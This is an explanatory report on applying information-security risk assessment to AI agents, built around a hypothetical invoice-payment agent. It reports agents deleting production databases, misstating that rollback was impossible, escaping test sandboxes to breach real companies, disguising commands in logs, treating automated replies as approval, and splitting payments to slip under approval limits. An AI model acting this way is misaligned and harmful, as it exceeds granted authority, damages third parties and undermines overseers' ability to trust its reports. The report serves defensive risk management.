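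A risk workshop that covers only attacks and breakdowns will miss more than this one case. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe several kinds of behaviour that involve neither. Even when access controls work as designed, an agent may find a shortcut that technically achieves its goal but defeats the purpose, which they call specification gaming. It may misread an ambiguous instruction, or go to extremes where nobody has enforced clear boundaries. It may also combine tools in an order nobody foresaw, so that a minor error becomes a major one.

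### Deleted databases

The agencies' examples are hypothetical, but companies have since reported real ones. One of the better documented cases involves PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates it to 24 April 2026. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it deleted the production database that the company's customers depended on. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the founder's account that a single call wiped the database and its backups and caused a 30-hour outage.

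Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, has confirmed the main facts. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to request the deletion. The token was valid, so Railway's system carried out the request, as it would have for any other program. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database. In Abdelwahab's account, it chose deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

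Two safeguards were missing. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also issues narrower tokens. Deletions through the API took effect immediately, while deletions on Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours. Railway recovered the data and has extended the 48-hour period to the API.

Abdelwahab's employer has an interest in blaming the agent more than the interface, though he admits the faults in both the interface and the token. His explanation of why the agent chose deletion is an interpretation, and he doesn't quote the agent's output to support it. The sequence of events is clearer than the reasons for the deletion, and it includes no attacker or broken component. A risk register with entries for "stolen token" and "disk failure" might have led the company to keep better backups, but it would not have led anyone to ask what a coding agent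 would do with a token it found.

A similar but less well documented case happened at Replit, whose agent builds software for its users. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry dates it to 18 July 2025, when the agent reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system. The freeze was evidently only an instruction, with no technical barrier to enforce it. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told its user that a rollback would not work, but the user recovered the data manually. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". The company then separated development databases from production ones, improved its rollback function and built a mode in which the agent can only plan.

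### Amazon's objection

Amazon rejects this description of such events. In December 2025, its AWS Cost Explorer service failed in one region of mainland China. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* puts the outage at about 13 hours and summarises reports that engineers had let Kiro, an AI coding tool, make changes. Kiro reportedly deleted and recreated part of its working environment. The Decoder, citing a Financial Times investigation, quotes a senior employee who called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention.

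Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that a role had broader permissions than it should have had, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or through manual action. On this view, the agent is a tool rather than a risk source. Amazon also stressed that the event was small, affecting a single service in one of 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it.

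The misconfigured role explains why the tool was able to delete the environment but not, if the newspaper's account is right, why it responded to an issue by doing so. ISO's phrase "alone or in combination" allows an assessor to record both the role and the agent as sources of risk. Amazon makes the tool and so has a reason to prefer the explanation that blames the role, while the employees quoted against that explanation are anonymous.

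The dispute makes little difference to the most obvious control, which is having a second person review access to production systems. Amazon now requires this review, and it helps whether the person or the agent is at fault. The dispute matters more for controls that a company might overlook. A team that records only a misconfigured role as a source of risk will check its other roles. If it also records the agent, it has a reason to ask which tasks the agent should not do alone, even with correctly configured access.

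### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model not intended for release could exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as agents in an isolated environment, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would reflect their full ability. From 8 July, agents found ways around the isolation and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to the breach the next day and disclosed the incident on 21 July.

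OpenAI also invited outside investigators. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, set up a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

Neither report describes an intention to harm Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the breach a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test and says the agents were looking for solutions online. METR concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

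"Unintentional" does not describe this well either, at least in the sense in which a clerk unintentionally mistypes a number. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they had written in their reasoning that it was outside the scope of their tasks. They were pursuing a goal that OpenAI had set, by means that it had not allowed. ISO's two terms do not describe that combination well in a technical source, and they would be awkward even for a human one.

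The source listed in a risk register also depends on which organisation keeps the register. Hugging Face detected an intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. For Hugging Face, "external attacker" was an adequate description of the source. OpenAI had no attacker to record. If its assessors had insisted on naming one, they could have listed outsiders who might break into the sandbox and missed the agents that escaped from it.

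Judging by OpenAI's figures, tasks that the agents couldn't solve may have set off the behaviour. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. These 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that worked longer were also more likely to join the board, and hard tasks take longer, so the figures don't separate the effect of an unreachable goal from the effect of time.

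Training had encouraged this habit. OpenAI found earlier cases in which a model was rewarded for getting around a broken or restricted set-up, and this kind of probing became more frequent over one of the training runs behind the research model. "Malfunction" is therefore a poor label, because the behaviour developed through the process that was supposed to make the model useful. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to investigate serious incidents by asking what "motives" drove the agents and how training and deployment produced them. The quotation marks are a sensible precaution, but investigators would have no reason to ask about motives after a hardware failure.

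The reports differ on whether the agents succeeded in falsifying records. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had disguised a command as a different one, always on a small scale. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two may be describing different records. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to check it. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Until someone resolves the difference, a company has reason to keep the logs of an agent's actions somewhere the agent can't write to.

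### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest cases dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed anything.

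The models had to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into fictional systems. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that provided the test environment. When the search led to real systems, the models treated those systems as part of the exercise.

The three models responded differently to signs that the targets were real:

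| Model | What happened | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it broke into a company with the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of production data | Its reasoning eventually identified the system as real in all four runs, but it carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour | Its reasoning noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
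| Internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic is cautious about inferring a trend towards better behaviour from this, since these were three separate incidents and not a controlled comparison. The total of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is also a poor estimate of the general failure rate, because it counts only the breaches Anthropic found, and most of the runs may never have presented an open path to a real company.

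Anthropic saw no evidence that any model had pursued a goal of its own, and it considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. Amazon argued similarly, and the open network connection was a human mistake. But Anthropic also writes that the models would probably not have gone onto the internet if their instructions had clearly stated which systems were in scope. By the practical test above, the goal and its wording therefore belong in the scenario along with the faulty configuration.

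As Anthropic's incidents illustrate, a model can also cause harm while doing what it was asked if it believes something false about the situation. The invoice agent could do so if a note in its instructions still described the payment system as a test version after the company had switched to the real one.

### Laboratory tests and finished products

The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened in developers' tests of hacking ability, without the usual safeguards. Companies use finished products under different conditions. After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how readily its models compromise systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, running the models with the instructions and surrounding software of Codex, its coding product, could reduce this tendency to less than 1% of the original level. OpenAI also found that its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky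 actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI examined. Anthropic states that its released models' safeguards would have blocked the behaviour.

These figures and claims come from the products' own developers. Even if they are right, they concern hacking, and a safeguard that looks for hacking may not react to an agent that uses valid access to change an account number. In the PocketOS case, a commercial agent running a released model deleted the database with a valid token.

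The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises that two laboratory disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical. That seems right for the invoice company too. It can use these tests to identify a type of scenario but not to estimate its likelihood, because its own agent has a different task, tools and safeguards. In this scenario, an agent meets an obstacle, finds that its access offers a way around it, and isn't stopped. The account of PocketOS fits the same sequence, although the obstacle there was an ordinary technical problem rather than an impossible test.

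### How far the insider comparison goes

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners compare an agent controlled by an attacker to an insider, because it can use its legitimate access to leak data or disable defences while appearing to function normally. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Are Here. Security Must Be an Accelerator for AI Transformation*, an opinion article, applies the idea to agents in general and calls for security teams to treat them as "first-class actors". Each agent would have its own identity, and software would compare its actions with what the organisation, the developer and the user intended, because an action can be allowed without being intended. The article offers no evidence that this works in practice, but the distinction applies to PocketOS, where the token allowed a deletion that nobody had intended.

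The comparison helps in choosing controls. Companies already limit what one employee can do alone, separate the person who changes an account from the person who pays into it, and keep records that neither can edit. The same controls work for an agent, which is why moving changes of bank details to a clerk could treat the risk of hidden instructions in the first assessment.

The comparison with a human insider is less useful for predicting an agent's behaviour. A manager who worries about an insider looks for signs such as debts, grudges or a sudden resignation, which an agent doesn't show. The threat of dismissal or prosecution deters many employees but has no such effect on software. A company can also get to know an employee over the years, whereas a model update can change an agent's behaviour overnight while its account and permissions stay the same.

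Abdelwahab adds that people who notice a mistake stop and ask for help, while agents tend to keep going and sometimes make things worse. This is too strong as a general rule, since Anthropic's research model did stop, and people also cover up mistakes. A clearer difference is that agents can act together in large numbers. A dishonest clerk has to find and persuade accomplices, whereas copies of an agent share the same training and often the same goal. In OpenAI's tests, about 700 of them joined one attack within days.

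### Whether the 2022 edition already covers this

Supporters of the existing method can reply that ISO/IEC 27005 can accommodate all of these cases, and much of its text supports that reply. The initial cause in a risk scenario need not be an attacker, and the definition of a threat doesn't mention malice. The three types of risk source are listed in a note to the definition of "risk source", not in the definition itself.

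The event-based approach goes further, because assessors already ask what the desired end state of each risk source is. The table of contents in Standards Australia's *AS/NZS ISO/IEC 27005:2024* (2024), the Australian and New Zealand adoption of the standard, lists an annex section on "Risk sources and desired end state". An assessor could enter the invoice agent as the source and "every invoice paid on time" as the desired end state. The assessor would then ask what the agent might do to reach that state and whom it would affect, and would arrive at the case of the misprinted account without needing a new concept.

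This is a good argument that the standard allows such an entry, but assessors may still not make one, because the note on types mentions intention only for people and a tool's default list may leave agents out. A company can easily fix this by adding "AI agent acting on its goal" to its list of sources and requiring a desired end state for that entry, as it would for a criminal. This would not endanger its certificate.

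The company can classify the agent differently in different scenarios. When a thief copies the agent's login key, the agent's credentials are an asset to protect. When hidden text in an invoice redirects payments, the attacker is the risk source and the agent is the insider whose access the attacker exploits. When the agent changes an account to get a legitimate invoice paid, the agent itself is the risk source, possibly together with the supplier's misprint. If the risk register includes only the first two scenarios, the company's treatments will be aimed only at outsiders.

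### A scenario without an attacker

An assessor can easily turn the agencies' description of an agent into a form for writing risk scenarios, though the agencies don't do so themselves. The form below replaces the attacker and motive with a goal, a trigger and the agent's access. It also includes the missing restraint, which the database deletions show matters at least as much as the agent's choice.

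The table applies the form to the invoice agent twice. The misprinted account involves the agent as originally described, and the split payment involves the same agent after the company has introduced the treatments from the first assessment.

| Field | Misprinted account | Split payment |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source | The invoice agent, with the supplier's misprint | The invoice agent |
| Goal | Pay every invoice by its due date | Pay every invoice by its due date |
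| Trigger | The account on an invoice differs from the record, so the payment can't go through | An invoice for €36,000 is due, but the manager has withheld approval because the goods have not arrived |
| Access | It can change bank details and pay | It can make payments of up to €10,000 without approval |
| Missing restraint | Nobody has to confirm the new account with the supplier | The approval limit applies to each payment, not to each invoice |
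| Event | The agent changes the record and pays another firm | The agent makes four payments of €9,000 over two days |
| Impact | The company still owes the supplier | The company has paid for goods it may never receive |

The assessors can rate both scenarios on the existing scales. Suppose suppliers misprint an account number six times a year, and a supplier that sends four invoices a month complains after a month, when €12,000 has gone to the wrong firm. The likelihood is 4 and the impact is 2, so the level of risk is 8, compared with 16 for the attack with hidden text, and the company could accept it.

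The entry is still useful despite its lower score, because it affects which treatment makes sense. If the company had considered only the attack, it might have chosen a mail filter that removes hidden text. Such a filter doesn't catch a misprint in a genuine invoice, but a clerk who phones the supplier catches both the misprint and the attack.

The split payment is more troublesome because the existing treatments don't reliably stop it. Two payments of €9,000 a day stay below the daily limit of €20,000 for each supplier. The unique payment reference includes the invoice number, and if the agent supplies that number, it can add "part 2", as a clerk paying in instalments might. The weekly comparison of invoices and payments shows no discrepancy either, because the four payments add up to the invoice amount.

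Suppose 60 large invoices a year are in dispute on their due date, and the agent splits the payment in one case in five. That makes 12 events a year, a likelihood of 5. At €36,000 each, the impact is 2, so the level is 10 and the company must treat the risk. If the agent did this in one case in ten, the likelihood would be 4 and the level 8. The form helps the assessors find the scenario but not its frequency.

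The treatment follows from the last restraint on the list. The payment system adds up all payments for an invoice before it applies the €10,000 limit, and it identifies the invoice from the record the software created when the email arrived, not from a number the agent enters. The company also changes the agent's goal to paying every approved invoice by its due date and reporting the others to a clerk, with a report counting as a finished task. OpenAI's figures on unsolved tasks suggest that letting the agent finish by reporting an invoice may matter, although nobody has tested this on this kind of work. The company should not rely on the new wording alone, since Replit's agent reportedly deleted a database during a code freeze.

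The assessors can look for further scenarios by listing everything that might keep the agent from its goal, such as a missing approval, a mismatched record, an unavailable system or a closed account. For each obstacle, they ask which of its four tools the agent could use to get around it. Four obstacles and four tools give 16 combinations, many of which yield no scenario. The people who pay suppliers must provide the list of obstacles, since they know what holds up an invoice and which shortcuts a busy clerk would take.

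## Whether likelihood can be estimated, and for how long

Whether the company had to treat the risk of split payments depended on a guess about how often the agent would make them. The company's records aren't enough to determine how often it would, and the evidence security teams normally use to estimate likelihood doesn't help much.

Security teams usually estimate likelihood from past incidents, attackers' motives, and how easily attackers could exploit a weakness. When an agent splits a payment on its own initiative, there is no attacker whose motives the team could study. The agent's goal plays a similar role, but it is the same for every invoice, so the team can't use it to estimate how often the agent will take a shortcut. Ease of exploitation is irrelevant because the agent uses rights the company gave it.

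Past incidents would be more useful for estimating likelihood if the company had a good record of them. A new agent has no record, and an older agent's record may come from a different model than the one it runs on now. Records also omit incidents that nobody noticed. Split payments are easy to miss, and when they are missed, the incident log looks the same whether the agent splits payments every month or never does.

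### Why the number of actions matters

The company knows how often the agent could go wrong because the finance department can count the disputed invoices. There are 60 a year, so the assessors have to estimate only the chance that the agent goes wrong on any one of them. FAIR similarly divides attacks into attempts and successes.

Other failures, such as misreading an account number, can happen on any of the 100,000 invoices the agent handles in a year. If p is the chance of failure per invoice and n is the number of invoices, then:

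Chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If an agent handles 100,000 invoices a year and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on each, the company has about a 63% chance of at least one failure a year (1 − 0.99999^100,000). A clerk with the same failure rate who handled 10,000 invoices a year would have a 9.5% chance.

| Chance of failure per invoice | Average failures a year | Chance of at least one a year | Likelihood on the company's scale |
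|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | Almost certain | 5 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 5 | 99.3% | 4 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 63% | 3 or 4 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 2 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 1% | 1 |

To get the lowest likelihood rating, "less than once in 20 years", the agent would have to fail on fewer than one invoice in two million. An assessor who thinks about one invoice at a time, though, would probably call most of these failures rare.

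The formula assumes that each invoice succeeds or fails independently. If failures instead come in batches of ten, as in the earlier loss estimates, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 means one batch every ten years on average, and the chance of any failure in a given year is only 9.5%.

### What clean test runs prove

A company can try to measure the failure rate by running the agent on test invoices before it pays real ones. Suppose it runs 1,000 and finds no errors. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers commonly ask how high p could be before a clean result becomes implausible, and they draw the line where the chance of one falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for small p gives approximately:

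Highest failure rate still plausible after n clean runs = 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3% after 1,000 runs without a failure. At 100,000 invoices a year, that would mean 300 failures, worth €900,000 at the average invoice amount. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 1,000 runs are too few to establish that.

The loss calculation used an estimate of one wrong payment in 20,000 from routine errors. To support that estimate, the company would need about 60,000 runs without an error. At 50 invoices an hour, this would take 150 working days, though the company could shorten the testing by running several copies of the agent at once. If one run failed, the company would need about 95,000 runs in total.

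These figures hold only if the test invoices resemble the real ones. Running the same 100 invoices 600 times shows how consistently the agent handles those 100, but gives little evidence of how it would handle invoices from a supplier whose layout isn't among them.

The company's existing test before a model update, on 500 past invoices, is weak by this standard, because a clean result still leaves room for a failure rate of 0.6%. It would very likely catch the fault that the assessors had in mind, though. If a new model mishandled two invoices in 100, the chance of 500 clean runs would be about one in 24,000. A fault that affected one invoice in 1,000 would go undetected 61% of the time and then cause 100 wrong payments a year, or €300,000.

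Testing takes far fewer runs once the assessors have a particular scenario to test. Split payments can arise only from the 60 disputed invoices, and with an impact of 2 the company accepts up to ten such events a year. It therefore needs evidence that the agent splits fewer than one disputed payment in six, and 18 clean runs on disputed invoices are enough to show this. This is a good reason to look for scenarios before testing. For scenarios nobody has found, the company would still have to test the agent on tens of thousands of ordinary invoices.

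Likelihood is harder to estimate for long tasks because each run is so expensive. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated break-in to a company network in which a typical run with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A thousand such runs would cost about $168,000 and still could not rule out a failure rate of 0.3%.

### Rates from the UK AI Security Institute

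Few published tests give both the number of unrequested harmful actions and the number of runs in which they could have occurred. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has produced two.

In July 2026, AISI had agents running on seven models try to solve simulated company networks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs. In 10 of them (about 8%), an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused.

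With so few runs, 8% is a loose estimate. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, call for a confidence interval with every score. For 10 out of 122, a 95% interval would run from about 4% to 15%, assuming the runs were independent. That assumption is doubtful in AISI's test, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

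The average also hides large differences between the models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0%, but up to 7% is plausible |

AISI deliberately tested the agents under unusual conditions. It gave them open internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block hacking. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat it as unsolvable within the permitted scope. According to OpenAI, the instructions named several systems as out of scope but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI writes that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

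A later Anthropic analysis of the same incident produced a much higher rate. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted the run from a particular point in the record, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The two rates are compatible because 21% is the chance that an ordinary run goes wrong, while 83% is the chance once a run has reached a dangerous point. To estimate a yearly frequency from the 83%, an assessor also needs to know how often runs reach that point.

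AISI ran its other test entirely in simulation, with other language models simulating the internet and the cyber classifiers again turned off. The agents faced hard hacking tasks on which earlier attempts had failed. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

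OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which summarises AISI's results, reports that cases fell from 60 in 499 runs (12%) when the instructions left internet access open to interpretation to 2 in 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. The 12% is well below the 29.2% reported elsewhere, probably because the figures come from different versions of the test or count different actions.

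Clear wording doesn't work equally well for every model and every kind of instruction. In AISI's follow-up work on the July incident, researchers edited the progress summary given to Mythos 5 to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate did not fall. The invoice company can't assume that a sentence that helped with one model will help with the next.

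### Why the rates don't transfer

The invoice agent doesn't hack, has no open internet connection and doesn't often face an impossible task. Those differences suggest a lower rate than in AISI's tests. But unlike the agents in those tests, it has permission to pay suppliers, and safeguards against hacking don't cover payments.

Which of two models takes more unauthorised actions can even depend on the test. OpenAI set its models some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted in the surrounding test system an easier but forbidden way to get the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. A company that relied on this result would expect fewer unauthorised actions after switching from Sol to Astra, whereas AISI's simulation would lead it to expect more than four times as many. OpenAI warns that Astra's zero is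 limited evidence about other tasks.

OpenAI also ran tests closer to the invoice agent's work, in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking records and complicated permissions, though each could be completed safely. The table shows how often the models made transactions without authority:

| Model | Without a confirmation policy | With a confirmation policy |
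|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and ask the user, cut the rate by four fifths for Sol but only by about a third for Astra. An assessor therefore can't assume that a control will be as effective on one model as it was on another.

OpenAI designed its tasks to cause mistakes, but most invoices are routine, so applying 4.3% to all 100,000 invoices would wrongly predict 4,300 unauthorised payments a year. Suppose the finance department finds that 200 invoices a year are about as confusing as OpenAI's tasks. At 4.3%, the agent would make eight or nine unauthorised payments a year, a likelihood of 4. At 7.4%, it would make about 15, a likelihood of 5. The result depends heavily on the figure of 200, which only the company can supply.

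The company can make better use of these tests by copying their design. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before an attack. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and the model sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An agent waiting for approval of a disputed invoice could treat a manager's out-of-office message the same way, so the company could include such a message in its 18 test runs.

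### Prompt injection

The assessors guessed that the agent would obey one in 25 of the 50 forged emails a year. For hidden instructions in invoices, they can replace that guess with published figures.

OpenAI reports that 99.79% of its own automated attacks on GPT-6 Astra failed, so about one in 480 succeeded. It also reports that Gray Swan, a company that develops attacks for testing AI systems, used 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, use tools and operate computers. Gray Swan estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would succeed against Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

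Suppose the invoice agent runs on GPT-6 Astra and every forged email is as effective as a test attack. Fifty emails are a little over three sets of 15 attempts, so the second measurement gives about 0.3 successful attacks a year.

| Basis for the estimate | Successful attacks a year | Likelihood | Level of risk at impact 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assessors' guess, 1 email in 25 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| OpenAI's automated attacks, 0.21% each | 0.1 | 2 | 8 |
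| Gray Swan's attacks, 8.5% per 15 attempts | 0.3 | 3 | 12 |

The company would have to treat the risk under the guess or the Gray Swan figure, but could accept it untreated under OpenAI's. The two test results concern the same model and appear in the same document. The company has no reason to prefer the lower one, because its attackers won't send a random sample of either test set. Many forged emails are crude, and some contain no hidden instruction, but a determined attacker can keep sending variants until one works. Moving changes of bank details to a clerk remains a sensible choice, because the risk still needs treatment at the higher test result.

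### Models that recognise a test

A measured rate is useful only if the agent behaves in the test as it would at work. Models increasingly write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. In a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work, GPT-6 Astra did so in 9.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. In the original work that OpenAI simulated, the rate was 0.76%.

The rates can be much higher in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's runs at one setting and 50.6% at a setting that allows more reasoning. Apollo also found very little misbehaviour in some of its tests, but it doesn't regard those low rates as substantial evidence that the model behaves well, because of the model's awareness and the short time Apollo had.

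A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than usual. If it correctly recognises a simulation, it may act in ways that it would not with a real supplier's money. AISI considers this possible in its simulated test and names it as the main limitation of the results. In the July incident, Mythos 5 attacked real targets, which its reasoning often treated as simulated. The company doesn't know which direction the error takes, so it can't correct a measured rate by adding a safety margin.

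OpenAI tried to check how much the models' awareness of being tested affected its simulation. It replayed 54,218 real coding tasks from its staff up to the last step and let each model complete that step. An automated monitor found serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking, in 34 of Astra's cases and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%. The reduction was 57% when OpenAI left out the cases in which either model had mentioned a test, so awareness doesn't seem to explain the improvement, at least where the models put it into words. But OpenAI also found that Astra has more control than Sol over what its written reasoning contains, so a lack of remarks about tests is weaker evidence that Astra was unaware of them.

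For ordinary companies, the replay method is the most promising idea in OpenAI's document. The invoice company has a year of real invoices. It could replay 60,000 of them through the agent with the payment tool disconnected and compare the proposed payments with what a clerk paid. Real invoices would give the model fewer signs of a test than invented ones, and 60,000 runs are enough to support a claim of one in 20,000. Replay can't show how the agent would react to a supplier's reply or an error message that didn't occur the first time.

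### What counts as a failure

Two testers watching the same runs can report different rates if they count different things. AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests, meaning the model took a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

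Suppose a model reaches the goal in 60 of 100 runs but cheats in 10 of those 60. Its success rate is 60% if the tester counts every goal reached, 50% if cheating counts as failure, and 56% (50 of 90) if the tester discards the 10 cheating runs. METR's measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 also depended on the scoring rule, and METR did not consider the figures robust.

The invoice company similarly has to choose whether to count attempts, which describe the agent alone, or losses, which also depend on its controls. If the agent tries to pay 20 invoices twice and the payment system blocks 19 of the attempts, the agent has failed 20 times but the company has lost money once. Raza and colleagues evaluate the whole system that a company deploys, including its prompts, tools and guardrails. This is the right choice for a likelihood rating, which should reflect what will happen. OpenAI ran most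 of the tests above without its full safeguards, so its rates are closer to counts of attempts.

It is useful to record both the loss rate and the attempt rate. If someone later removes the duplicate check to speed up payments, the company should expect 20 double payments, which it can predict from the attempt rate but not from the loss rate.

### How long an estimate holds

ISO/IEC 27001 requires organisations to repeat the risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed or occur. Because this includes proposed changes, a company can reassess the risk before it connects an agent to a new tool. The standard lets each organisation decide which changes are significant.

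With conventional software, a new version is the obvious reason to revisit a likelihood estimate. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) assesses one released version of an agent at a time and cites earlier work that warns against treating agent-safety scores as stable. But an agent can also change while its version number stays the same. The paper's list of new kinds of failure includes silent changes that a provider makes to the model.

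| What changes | Example for the invoice agent | Estimate that may no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider replaces the model or alters it under the same name | Every rate measured in tests |
| Tools | The agent can now issue refunds | The list of scenarios, since a refund offers a new way around an obstacle |
| Access | The approval limit rises from €10,000 to €25,000 | How often an error passes without approval, and its impact |
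| Memory | The agent starts to keep notes from one session to the next | The chance of repeated errors, since one false note can affect many invoices |
| Connected agents | A supplier starts using its own agent to answer queries | The chance that the agent receives misleading text or an automatic approval |

The company itself approves new tools, access rights and memory, so it can make reassessment part of the approval. The supplier's agent is harder to notice, because nobody at the company has to approve it. Changes to the agent's goal or instructions should also prompt reassessment, given how strongly one clarification affected GPT-6 Astra. So should changes to the amount of computing the agent may use on a task, since AISI found that raising such limits changes what agents can do in tests.

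A likelihood estimate can also become outdated because attackers get better tools, even if the company's own agent hasn't changed. AISI built a well-defended simulated network called Zero Energy, without deliberately including an attack path through it. GPT-5.6 Sol did not take control of the network in any run, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every completed run. The median cost per success fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

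Real networks differ from this one. Help Net Security reports that the models' safeguards were off, no security staff responded to the attack, and a faulty router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre still advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It expects openly available models to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027.

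This affects the invoice company's likelihood rating of 2 for stolen credentials, which is based on one theft in ten years. Nearly all of that record comes from a time when a thief needed skill and patience. If thefts became three times as common, the rating would rise to 3, and the untreated risk would reach the level at which the company stops the agent from running.

AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and it writes that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Testing new models is AISI's job and it still reacted late, so an ordinary company that reviews its risks once a year will probably react late too. AISI now requires a reason each time it grants a test internet access.

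### The cost of reassessment

Reassessing an agent continuously would be expensive if it meant a full assessment after every change. Suppose each assessment takes four people two days, or 64 hours, at €40 an hour, for a total of €2,560. If the model changes four times a year and other parts of the agent change eight times, the twelve assessments cost €30,720. That is more than the €30,300 the company expects to lose each year from routine errors and the rare incident together.

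It could instead match the effort to the type of change. After each of the twelve changes, the company would rerun its 500 test invoices and a clerk would spend three hours reviewing the differences, at a cost of €120 per change. It would repeat the full assessment only for changes to tools or access, perhaps three a year. The total for the year would be €9,120. Companies can also save on testing. AISI has published a tool that continues a test where the result is uncertain and stops it where the estimate is precise or stable.

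Between changes, the company can monitor the failures it already counts. It expects five wrong payments a year from routine error. If that estimate is right, three or more in one month would happen by chance only about once in nine years, so three in a month is a reasonable trigger for reassessment. If the true rate rose tenfold, the company would reach that trigger within the first month in about four cases out of five. Monitoring takes little extra work because the accounts department already compares invoices and payments every week.

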